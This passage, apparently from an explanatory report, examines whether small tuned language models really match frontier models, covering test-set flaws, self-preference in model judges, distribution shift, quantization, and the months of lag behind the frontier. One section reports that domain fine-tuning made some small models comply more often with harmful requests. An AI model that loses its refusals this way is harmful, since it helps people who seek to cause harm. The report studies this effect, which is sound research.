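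Random labelling errors favour whichever model is behind, usually the small one. If annotators instead make the same mistake throughout the training and test sets, a small model tuned on that data learns the mistake, while an untuned frontier model loses marks for correct answers.

To find bad labels, an expert can recheck every item where at least one model disagrees with the official answer. The expert shouldn't know which model gave which answer. Rechecking only the frontier model's errors would favour that model, because it would fix the label mistakes that hurt it and leave the ones that hurt only the small model.

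Marking programs also need checking. Lorenzo and colleagues confirmed that each of their programs gave full marks to a reference solution and zero to unchanged code. For nearly half the tasks, they also tested the program on alternative solutions, lazy solutions and solutions designed to fool it.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

An easy test can hide a large gap because both models get most of the questions right, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose a test has 900 routine questions that both models answer correctly and 100 hard ones, of which the frontier model gets 80 right and the small model 50. The frontier model scores 98% overall and the small model 95%. That 3-point gap is a fair summary if the real work has the same mix of questions, but for a buyer who needs help only with hard cases, the gap is 30 points.

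Scoring each level of difficulty separately shows how the gap between models changes with the difficulty of the questions. On questions that Stanishevskii and colleagues modelled on the CFA exams for investment analysts, Qwen3 235B led Qwen3 8B by 10 points at the first level, 30 at the second and 21 at the third. A test with only first-level questions would have made the small model look much closer to the large one than it was at the other two levels.

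Score ceilings can also make a small model's lead look smaller. On CoNLL04, the dataset that a lookup table can solve perfectly, GPT-5.4 scored above 0.9, so no model could beat it by much. Excluding CoNLL04 from the general average in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* would increase the lead of the best model under a billion parameters by about a point.

Some multiple-choice tests have a similar flaw. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which models could pick the right option without reading the question. A small model trained on such questions could learn the shortcut and score well without the specialist knowledge.

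Making a test harder can introduce a different bias. If researchers keep only questions that a frontier model fails, that model's score will be low by design, and a small model that wasn't used in the selection may seem closer to it in accuracy than it really is. Lorenzo and colleagues chose their final 100 tasks partly because they were difficult for current frontier models. Cole and colleagues also rejected tasks on which a frontier model already did well, and they warn that this can put the models used for selection at a disadvantage. They reduced the risk by measuring difficulty with four models from two companies, but a comparison with small models would be safer if the choice of questions didn't depend on any model's answers.

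### When a model marks the answers

Long answers are hard for an ordinary program to mark, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. These judges have a known tendency to give higher marks to longer answers and to their own answers, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular set of 805 prompts, therefore corrects for length.

Li and colleagues (not the Li of the factual recall study) tested whether this preference extends to small models trained on the judge's answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the trained copies against one another.

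For each pair of judges, they compared the win rate that a judge gave its own student with the rate that the other judge gave the same student. If *own* and *other* are those two rates, the bias for one student is

(*own* − average) / average, where average = (*own* + *other*) / 2

and the final score is the mean for the two students. For Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, it was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, that would mean each judge preferred its own student about 62% of the time, while the other judge preferred that student only 38% of the time.

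The bias was 16.4% for the Llama and Gemini pair but almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two write in similar ways. It also weakened when the judge was less closely related to the model that had taught the student. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a close relative from the same family, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o's student, and was 2.8% with older relatives as judges.

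In each of three model families, the judges' bias favoured the smallest student most. Li and colleagues suggest that very small models mainly pick up features that recur in the teacher's answers, such as formatting. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a simple classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so each teacher's influence was detectable in its student's answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias between GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%.

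When GPT-4o is the judge, a small model distilled from it could therefore beat a Claude model partly by writing like the judge. The advantage might largely cancel out against GPT-4o itself, since the judge would favour both. The experiment compared students only with one another, so it doesn't measure how the bias affects the gap between a small model and a frontier model. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

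Researchers can check how far to trust a model judge by comparing its choices with human judgments. Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student and subtracted how often it wrongly preferred the other model. The difference was 17.8 points in the student's favour. Changing the judge's instructions didn't reduce this bias (18.3), and having it reason step by step reduced it only a little (15.6). Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples cut the bias to 7.3 points.

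Those comparisons came from general collections of human preferences, so they are weak evidence of whether a judge can spot a dangerous dose or a misread contract clause. For specialist work, doctors or lawyers should mark a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge's errors favour one model, researchers can correct for this or have the experts mark more of the answers. Using a judge unrelated to either model or its teacher lowers the risk, though developers often don't disclose whose outputs they trained on. Researchers can avoid the problem altogether where the work can be run or measured, as Cole and colleagues did by scoring every engineering task without a model judge.

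## Does a good test score carry over to real use?

Developers usually test a tuned small model on data very similar to its training data, and its accuracy can fall sharply when users send it other kinds of input. Frontier models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but usually less. A small model that outscores a frontier model on the test can therefore be less accurate in real use.

### Expected and unexpected inputs

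A held-out test set shows whether a model has merely memorised answers. But its examples usually have the same source, period, format and labelling rules as the training examples. Mastercard's test transactions, for instance, came from the same labelled collection as its training transactions.

Live inputs are less uniform than test inputs. A bank may change the layout of its transaction texts, or a new kind of payment company may fit none of the existing fields. A customer may write in another language, or paste in a complaint where the system expects a transaction. Researchers call such changes distribution shift. The shift can also be gradual. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

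Suppose a small model scores 95 on expected inputs and 40 on unexpected ones, while a frontier model scores 90 and 85. If *u* is the share of unexpected inputs, the averages are

small model = 95 − 55*u*

frontier model = 90 − 5*u*

| Unexpected inputs | Small model | Frontier model | Small model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 92.25 | 89.75 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 89.5 | 0 |
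| 20% | 84.0 | 89.0 | −5.0 |

At 10%, the small model's five-point lead is gone. In general,

break-even share = lead on expected inputs / (lead on expected inputs + deficit on unexpected inputs)

which here is 5 / (5 + 45), or 10%. If the small model scored 70 on unexpected inputs instead of 40, the break-even share would be 25%.

A buyer can estimate *u* by checking a sample of live inputs, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 20 of 200 inputs are unexpected, the 95% interval for *u* runs from about 6% to 14%, so the small model could be anywhere from 2 points ahead to 2 points behind. Sending unexpected inputs to a larger model would help, but as *HARISSA* (2026) points out, a system that runs only on local machines has no larger model to send them to.

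### The same task with data from another source

Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss on Italian medical texts in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*. They tuned Qwen3-1.7B on about 5,500 examples of five tasks, such as filling in forms from clinical notes, and compared it with Qwen3-32B, which had four worked examples in its prompt. Qwen3-32B is not a frontier model, and the broadest definition of "small" includes it. The tuned model averaged 63.9 and the larger one 54.7. On six datasets not used in training, the tuned model scored 39.3 and the larger one 61.7.

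Part of that reversal comes from a change in the mix of tasks. The six unseen datasets cover only two of the five tasks, extracting medical terms and answering exam questions. Averaging the published scores for those two tasks alone gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Datasets used in training | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, tuned | 63.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, four worked examples | 66.3 | 61.7 |

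The larger model's lead on these two tasks grew from 3 points to 22 on the unseen datasets, as the small model's scores fell by 24 points and the larger model's by about 5. The small model had won overall because of the other three tasks. Ferrazzi and colleagues had no second dataset for those, so nobody knows whether it would keep its lead on them with data from another source. Tuning still helped on the unseen datasets, where Qwen3-1.7B scored only 33.2 without it, even with worked examples.

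Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, found a similar pattern in a comparison that included a frontier model. The models graded texts from 1 to 5 against a set of criteria, in English, Spanish or Basque. The researchers tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on 100,000 graded answers, which they had also translated into Spanish and Basque. They built the RECON test in the same way as the training data, while the FLASK test consists of 2,000 answers graded by people. The scores below are correlations with the official grades, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. Latxa is a version of Llama adapted to Basque.

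| Model | RECON, English | RECON, Basque | FLASK, English | FLASK, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, untuned | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Latxa 8B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, untuned | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, tuned | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2, untuned | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

On RECON, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2 in English and beat it in Basque. On FLASK it was far behind in both languages, and also behind the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. Spanish showed the same reversal against the 70-billion-parameter model, although there GPT-5.2 already led on RECON. (Another table in the paper gives the tuned 8-billion-parameter model higher RECON scores in Spanish and Basque, at 0.82 and 0.81.)

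Tuning improved the small model a little on FLASK but made the large one worse. With each round of training, the large model gave the top grade of 5 more often than the human graders did. A large model that can already do a task can therefore get worse at it when trained on data that doesn't match its eventual use.

The drop in scores between the two tests has more than one cause, because both the texts and the source of the grades changed. OpenAI models generated both the training data and RECON, whereas people graded FLASK. The tuned models had probably learned some of the OpenAI models' grading habits, which raises their scores on RECON but not on FLASK.

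A model's score on one unfamiliar dataset may not predict its score on another, though testing on one is better than testing on none. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed models from two families through tuning and scored them on several unfamiliar datasets. After allowing for performance on the familiar data, they found no general pattern, as doing well on one unfamiliar dataset could go with doing well or badly on another, depending on the model. A buyer therefore needs test inputs that resemble the unfamiliar cases in their own work.

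### Another language

Small models can lose far more accuracy than frontier models when users write in a language with little training text. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question was whether a patient who felt well after two months could stop tuberculosis treatment, which normally lasts six. Two Hausa speakers marked the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful.

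Five local models with 4 to 9 billion parameters averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while a frontier model from Google's Gemini family scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. The local models gave harmful answers to 5% of the English questions and 38% of the Hausa ones. The Hausa figure fell to 25% when Gabriel and colleagues counted unintelligible replies as harmful only in emergencies. The frontier model gave no harmful answers in either language. Two of the local models had medical training, which gave them no advantage in Hausa.

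The study is small, with 128 answers, and it scored failures unevenly. Gabriel and colleagues left out requests to the frontier model that failed because of service errors, but gave a local model zero for a missing answer. One local model, MedGemma 4B, ran out of time on most of the Hausa questions. The uneven scoring can't explain the whole gap, because other local models gave fluent answers that were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answered in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. The best local model, Gemma 2 9B, scored only 0.67 in Hausa.

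### Rewording and untidy text

Users also phrase the same request in different ways. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) gave Qwen3 models ten wordings of an instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model ranks the passages.

| Model | Lowest and highest score before tuning | Spread before tuning | Spread after tuning |
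|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.20 to 0.48 | 0.091 | 0.027 to 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 to 0.69 | 0.033 | 0.014 to 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.69 to 0.73 | 0.013 | 0.009 to 0.019 |

(The spread is the standard deviation over the ten wordings. The two figures after tuning come from models trained with two different instructions.)

Tuning cut the spread across the ten wordings of the instruction by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models, even though none of those wordings had appeared in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. So tuning can make a small model less sensitive to the instruction's wording.

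In most business systems, however, the instruction stays the same and the text to be processed varies. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested a small tuned classifier on sorting 195 texts into 12 topics. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 77% when the texts were in capitals, and also to 77% when 15% of the characters contained errors. A simple baseline that only weighs which words occur scored 88% on both the clean and the all-capitals texts, so it beat the tuned model on capitals. A program could convert capitals before the model reads the text, but only if the developers anticipate the problem.

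Rewording exam-style questions lowers the scores of small and large models alike. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports losses for most of a large group of models. Some of the loss may be due to contamination, since having memorised a question helps a model less when the wording changes.

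Larger models tend to be more consistent when a question is reworded, with exceptions. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) measured how much a model's accuracy on a question varied across three wordings. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.14 for Qwen3-4B and 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B overstates its inconsistency, because the test kept only questions that this model had answered inconsistently. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B varied less than Llama 3.1 405B, a model about a hundred times its size.

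### What domain training changes outside the domain

A test of legal extraction doesn't show how a tuned model responds when someone asks it about a common myth or requests help with a crime. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) measured both kinds of response before and after domain training. The study used LoRA to train three models, with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters, on healthcare, legal or financial data, and repeated the training three times for each combination of model and domain.

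The first measure is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions to which language models often give fluent but false answers. The second is the share of 200 harmful requests that the model did not refuse. These are the average changes, in percentage points:

| Model | Measure | Before training | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | TruthfulQA score | 53.1 | −6.9 | −0.8 | −5.6 |
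| Gemma-2 2B | Harmful requests not refused | 1.5 | +10.3 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TruthfulQA score | 43.4 | −2.6 | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful requests not refused | 8.5 | +4.8 | +1.7 | +2.7 |
| TinyLlama 1B | TruthfulQA score | 37.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| TinyLlama 1B | Harmful requests not refused | 100.0 | −3.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The effect of specialist training depended on the model and the domain. Gemma-2 lost more than a tenth of its TruthfulQA score after healthcare or finance training, while Llama 3.2 improved slightly after legal or finance training. TinyLlama had refused nothing before the training, so its refusal rate could not fall. Paramkusham also trained every model on data with misleading statements added to about 60% of the examples, and this made no consistent difference.

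Three methods meant to preserve safety didn't reduce how often Gemma-2 and Llama 3.2 complied with harmful requests. One of them, mixing general safety data into the training, lowered the two models' refusal rate on harmful requests by 9.6 percentage points on average, and by almost 45 points for Gemma-2 in healthcare. Most of the "safety" examples were helpful answers rather than refusals, so they may have taught the models to comply.

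Such measurements are easy to get wrong. The first version of the paper reported that legal training raised the share of requests that Llama 3.2 didn't refuse from 13% to 70%. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals that the trained model wrote with a curly one. After correction, the share rises only from 8.5% to 10.2%. The corrected program still only detects refusals and doesn't check whether a reply would help anyone do harm. The study includes no frontier model and nothing above 2.6 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the training has a similar downside for larger models.

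### The compressed copy

Researchers often test a model with 16 bits per parameter, while users run a copy quantized to 8 or 4 bits. Quantization usually reduces accuracy only slightly on specialist tasks. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) found little loss in most of its tests of extraction, classification and question answering. *Medmarks* found a small but consistent penalty for a 4-bit version of Qwen3 30B-A3B, and cites earlier work in which smaller models lost more.

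*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When quantized to 8 bits, none lost more than 1.9% of its score on the multiple-choice tests. At 4 bits, the results varied by model. On MedQA, which uses US licensing exam questions, Med42-8B fell from 61.0% to 56.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 59.6% to 58.9%.

The largest reported losses from quantization are less reliable. BioMistral-7B lost a fifth of its score on MedMCQA, falling from 21% to 17%, but guessing would give about 25%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 27% on emergency conversations, but there were only 19 of them. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.49 to 0.38 on open-ended health conversations, but each model graded its own answers, so quantization may have changed the grading as well as the answers. The refusal results are based on more data, 450 harmful medical requests.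 Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of them at full precision and 30.7% at 4 bits, although its exam accuracy barely changed.

The number of bits doesn't fully predict how much accuracy a compressed model loses. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3% at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. A related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. Milder compression should do less damage, so the particular 8-bit method or software probably caused the drops. The sample text used to calibrate the compression can also affect accuracy. Twagirayezu and Mitra's 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.1% on MedQA when they calibrated it on Wikipedia text and 26.9% when they used medical exam questions. A buyer should therefore test the exact file it will use, on the software that will run it.

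### Evidence from the field

There seems to be no independent account from 2025 or 2026 of a hospital, company or public body that replaced a frontier model with a small one and then measured errors in live use. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes clinical deployments of language models in general as "largely vendor-reported", with few large independent evaluations.

The closest case comes from home care. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who measured noise in evaluations) describes a system that decides which caregivers to contact about an open shift. The system runs on GPT-5.4-nano, a hosted budget model rather than a frontier one. Wang tuned Qwen3-8B on 11,621 of the system's recorded decisions and tested it by replaying other recorded cases.

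The tuned model matched 91.3% of the recorded decisions. When GPT-5.4-nano was rerun on 150 of its old prompts, it repeated its earlier decision only 72.7% of the time. A professional scheduler judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made which decision. In the 77 cases where the tuned model's decision differed from the recorded one, the scheduler preferred the tuned model's 48 times. Weighted to represent all the test cases, accuracy was 88.8% for the tuned model and 86.6% for the recorded decisions.

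The tuned model rejected 2.4% of the caregivers the scheduler would have approved, compared with 9.8% for the hosted model. But it approved 27.3% of those the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the hosted model. Which model is better depends on whether an agency would rather miss a suitable caregiver or contact an unsuitable one.

Wang's replay is still a test on expected inputs. The cases came from the same 17 organisations as the training data, and only 880 of the 1,604 had prompts short enough for the set-up that served the small model. The results therefore leave out the longest 45% of cases, which a live system would have to handle. The tuned model had not yet gone live when Wang wrote the paper.

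Hospitals have put local models into use, but their reports don't measure how accurate the models are in real use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes how use of a model on a hospital's own machines grew from a pilot with 28 physicians to 1,028 users, but it measures adoption rather than accuracy. In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), 22 radiologists tried a local model in their routine work. One of the 18 who used it to correct reports noticed a critical error, as did one of the five who used it to structure CT reports. These figures count users who noticed an error, so they don't give the share of outputs that were wrong. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* tested a 7-billion-parameter model on invented patient scenarios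 and concluded that nurses still had to review its answers on symptoms and risk.

Some published figures for small models in hospitals should be ignored. *Small Language Models for Developing Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a systematic review, lists pilots with precise results, such as 94% task completion in a rural hospital, but labels several entries "[Placeholder]".

Measuring errors in live use is feasible. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared the care of patients whose clinicians had AI support with the care of patients whose clinicians didn't. Physicians rated the errors in both groups, and error rates were lower with the support. The study didn't test a small model as a replacement, but the same design would work for one.

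### Hosted models change too

A test score can also go out of date when a provider updates or withdraws a hosted model. An update may make the model worse at a particular job. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025) cites a Stanford study in which GPT-4's code generation got worse within months of its launch, although newer models generally made fewer errors. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025) describes developers whose programs stopped with the message "That model does not exist", typically because they relied on an outdated version of the service. Other developers found that a hosted model could no longer call tools after they fine-tuned it.

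An organisation that keeps a small model on its own machines avoids this. The model file stays the same until someone replaces it, so a test result remains valid as long as the inputs and software don't change either. A customer of a hosted service has to keep test cases and rerun them after every update, and may have to rewrite prompts at short notice when the provider withdraws a version.

A tuned model does not adapt when the rules of the task change. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system that went live in June 2026. Its developers had enough labelled data to try tuning a model but decided against it, because every revision of the clinical rules would have required retraining, and the medical team could not have read or edited rules stored in a model's parameters. They put the rules in a separate program instead, where a clinician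 can add one without waiting for engineers to test the language model again.

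## Is the gap closing over time?

Small and frontier models both keep improving, so researchers often measure the gap as the number of months between a frontier model first reaching a score and a small model matching it. On well-known general tests, models that fit on one gaming graphics card have trailed by about 6 to 12 months. The lag is probably longer on private tests, and much longer on factual recall.

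### Months of lag

In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model from LG, scored 74%. No frontier model in Epoch AI's data had reached 74% before o1, so the small model was about 7 months behind the frontier.

This calculation looks back, and gives the age of the frontier level that small models have now reached. A buyer may care more about when a small model will match today's best model, but nobody can measure that until it happens. If both kinds of model improve steadily, the two lags are

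backward-looking lag = gap in points / points the frontier gains per month

forward-looking lag = gap in points / points small models gain per month

Suppose small models are 12 points behind frontier models, and frontier models gain 2 points a month while small models gain 1. Small models then match the frontier of 6 months ago, but they will need 12 months to reach today's frontier. By then, frontier models will have gained another 24 points.

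The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model. When its parameters became public on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

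A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still score much lower if the frontier has just improved sharply. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a commercial model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best commercial model scored 60.

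### Models that fit on one gaming card

Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months comes from four measures. For each one, it drew a straight line through the scores of the best small models over time and another through those of the best frontier models, then calculated the average distance between the lines in months:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
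| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index included the other two tests at the time. On LM Arena, small models gained about 125 rating points a year and frontier models about 80, so small models were catching up, even though their average lag was longest on this measure.

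The data end in August 2025, and there seems to be no later estimate made in the same way, but published scores allow a rough update. In early December 2026, the best models under 40 billion parameters scored about 300 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Raschka reports that the frontier first reached 323 on that index with Claude Fable 5, 177 days before 3 December. The frontier must have reached 300 by then, so small models were at least about 6 months behind.

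The frontier stood at 368 on 3 December, up by at most 45 points in those 177 days. At that pace, a 68-point gap would be a lag of about 9 months. This assumes the frontier rose at the same pace before Claude Fable 5, which may not be true. Still, the estimate falls within Epoch AI's range, so the lag on general tests doesn't seem to have changed much since 2025.

Even smaller models have improved quickly. In December, a new model with about 4.2 billion parameters scored 281 on the Progress Index (Artificial Analysis, *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters*, 2026), compared with 242 for the best of the smallest models in late November. It also outscored the 7-billion-parameter model that had led the models under 10 billion.

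The new model uses an average of 121,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, which would take about 40 minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second. A small model can therefore match an old frontier score and still be too slow for some of the work that the frontier model did.

### Open-weight models of any size

Most 2026 estimates of lag cover open-weight models of any size, including ones with a trillion parameters. People need a model's parameters to run it on their own devices, so small models used this way are open-weight, and the best of them on a test can't be ahead of the best open-weight model. The lag for these small models is therefore at least as long as the lag for open-weight models overall.

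A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones depends on whether the test questions are public. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and counted the months between the first commercial model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Open-weight models now trail by about 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The difference is probably due to contamination and training towards the public tests.

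The method requires considerable judgement because few benchmarks have results for every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which crossings to count, and the analysts overruled some of its decisions. Some of the difference between public and private tests may also have other causes. To keep private questions private, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside providers, whose versions can be slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this could have raised its models' scores and made the lag look longer.

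A change to the Intelligence Index supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a version in which 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. But the new version also has harder tests, which may separate the models better, so privacy may not explain the whole increase in the gap.

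Two of Epoch AI's four measures for small models, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, are public tests, and a third consisted partly of public tests. If private tests lengthened the lag for small models in the same proportion as for open-weight models in general, the lag of 6 to 7 months on those three measures would become 11 to 13 months. This is only a guess, since the analysis didn't measure small models separately, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that the lag may be longer in real use.

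It's unclear whether the lag of open-weight models is changing, and none of the three analyses finds that it has narrowed steadily since the start of 2025. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 came out, and has grown since. Raschka's figures instead put DeepSeek R1 further behind at release (130 days) than Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024 (71 days) or Kimi K3 from 2026 (95 days). Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that this was slightly longer than in October 2025.

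A lag on benchmarks may also be a poor guide to usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that people pay Anthropic for. On that view, open-weight models came closer to the frontier in 2026, even though their lag on tests didn't shrink.

### From 23% to 71% in two years

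*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is widely quoted as a sign of rapid progress. It tested more than 20 "local" models on about a million single questions and requests. Half were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, and about 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams. The best local model's success rate rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025.

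The paper's label for this figure, a win-or-tie rate against frontier models, describes only the ChatGPT prompts, where a model judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from 2025. On the other three sets of questions, the rate is the share of correct answers. The paper also identifies the judge inconsistently, as GPT-4o in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing other models' answers with its own.

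Local models from all three years had to match answers from the same 2025 model, so the 2023 model's 23.2% doesn't show how far it was behind the frontier of 2023. The rise to 71.3% shows that local models got much better at a fixed set of tasks, but not whether they gained on the frontier, which was also improving.

The three models also differ in size. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a model as local if it has up to 20 billion active parameters, regardless of its total parameters. The 2023 model has 47 billion total parameters, the 2024 model has 8 billion, and the 2025 model, GPT-OSS-120B, has 120 billion, far too many to fit on a gaming card. A fairer comparison uses two models of about 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.7% in 2024 and Qwen3-8B scored 57.5% in 2025, a gain of 9 points instead of 23. But Qwen3-32B fits on a gaming card and scored 69.5%, nearly as much as GPT-OSS-120B.

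The results depended far more on the type of question than on the year's headline figure suggests. These are the scores of GPT-OSS-120B in five subjects:

| Subject | ChatGPT prompts, win or tie | Graduate-level exam, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 93.4% | 72.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 90.0% | 51.6% |
| Business and finance | 89.3% | 52.5% |
| Medicine and healthcare | 88.9% | 48.0% |
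| Law | 87.1% | 43.6% |

On the chat prompts, the rate at which models won or tied hardly varied by subject. But this measure may not be able to tell good models apart, since GPT-5 won or tied 81.9% of the time, less often than GPT-OSS-120B. On the exam, scores in law were 29 points lower than in computing and mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 15 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro across all exam subjects, so a gap remained where the questions needed specialist knowledge.

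Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions. This figure assumes an ideal choice among all the local models. If any of the 20 or more gets a question right, the question counts as handled, although a user wouldn't know which model to ask. On a multiple-choice test, this rewards luck. One of the two exams has ten options per question, and 20 models that guessed independently at random would between them "handle" 88% of it:

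1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The models did much better than guessing, so luck explains only part of the result. The 71.3% for a single model is still the better guide to what a user could expect from one machine.

### The falling price of a given score

Falling prices are further evidence that a fixed level of ability becomes easier to reach over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the price of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and late 2025. They calculated each model's price by multiplying the tokens it used on the benchmark by the price per token at the time. On science and mathematics tests, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell fastest for high scores, by a factor of about 31 a year for the top group and only 1.7 for the lowest.

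Some of this comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers. To remove those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any provider can sell, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better models and methods. Over the same period, the cost of running a whole benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose, because developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer.

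A lower price doesn't always mean a smaller model, because a mixture-of-experts model can be cheap to run and still be too large to fit on a gaming graphics card.

### Months or years?

Epoch AI estimates that models on personal hardware are only months behind the frontier, while Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, puts the lag at years. Both can be right, because the lag depends on the hardware, the task and whether one counts forward or backward in time.

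The gaming card in Epoch AI's estimate costs up to $2,500, and most people own weaker hardware. On the current Intelligence Index, the best model that fits on such a card scored 25 in December 2026. The new 4-billion-parameter model, which could fit on a phone, scored 15. The leading frontier model had scored 58 in October.

Forecasts can also imply a longer lag than past data do. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since a commercial model had reached that level 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 did, even this optimistic forecast implies that the gaming card would reach it about 21 months after the frontier. The forecast also requires models to shrink quickly, because GLM-5.2 has about 19 times as many parameters as the card can hold. An efficiency gain of 3 times a year would shrink models only about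 5-fold in 18 months.

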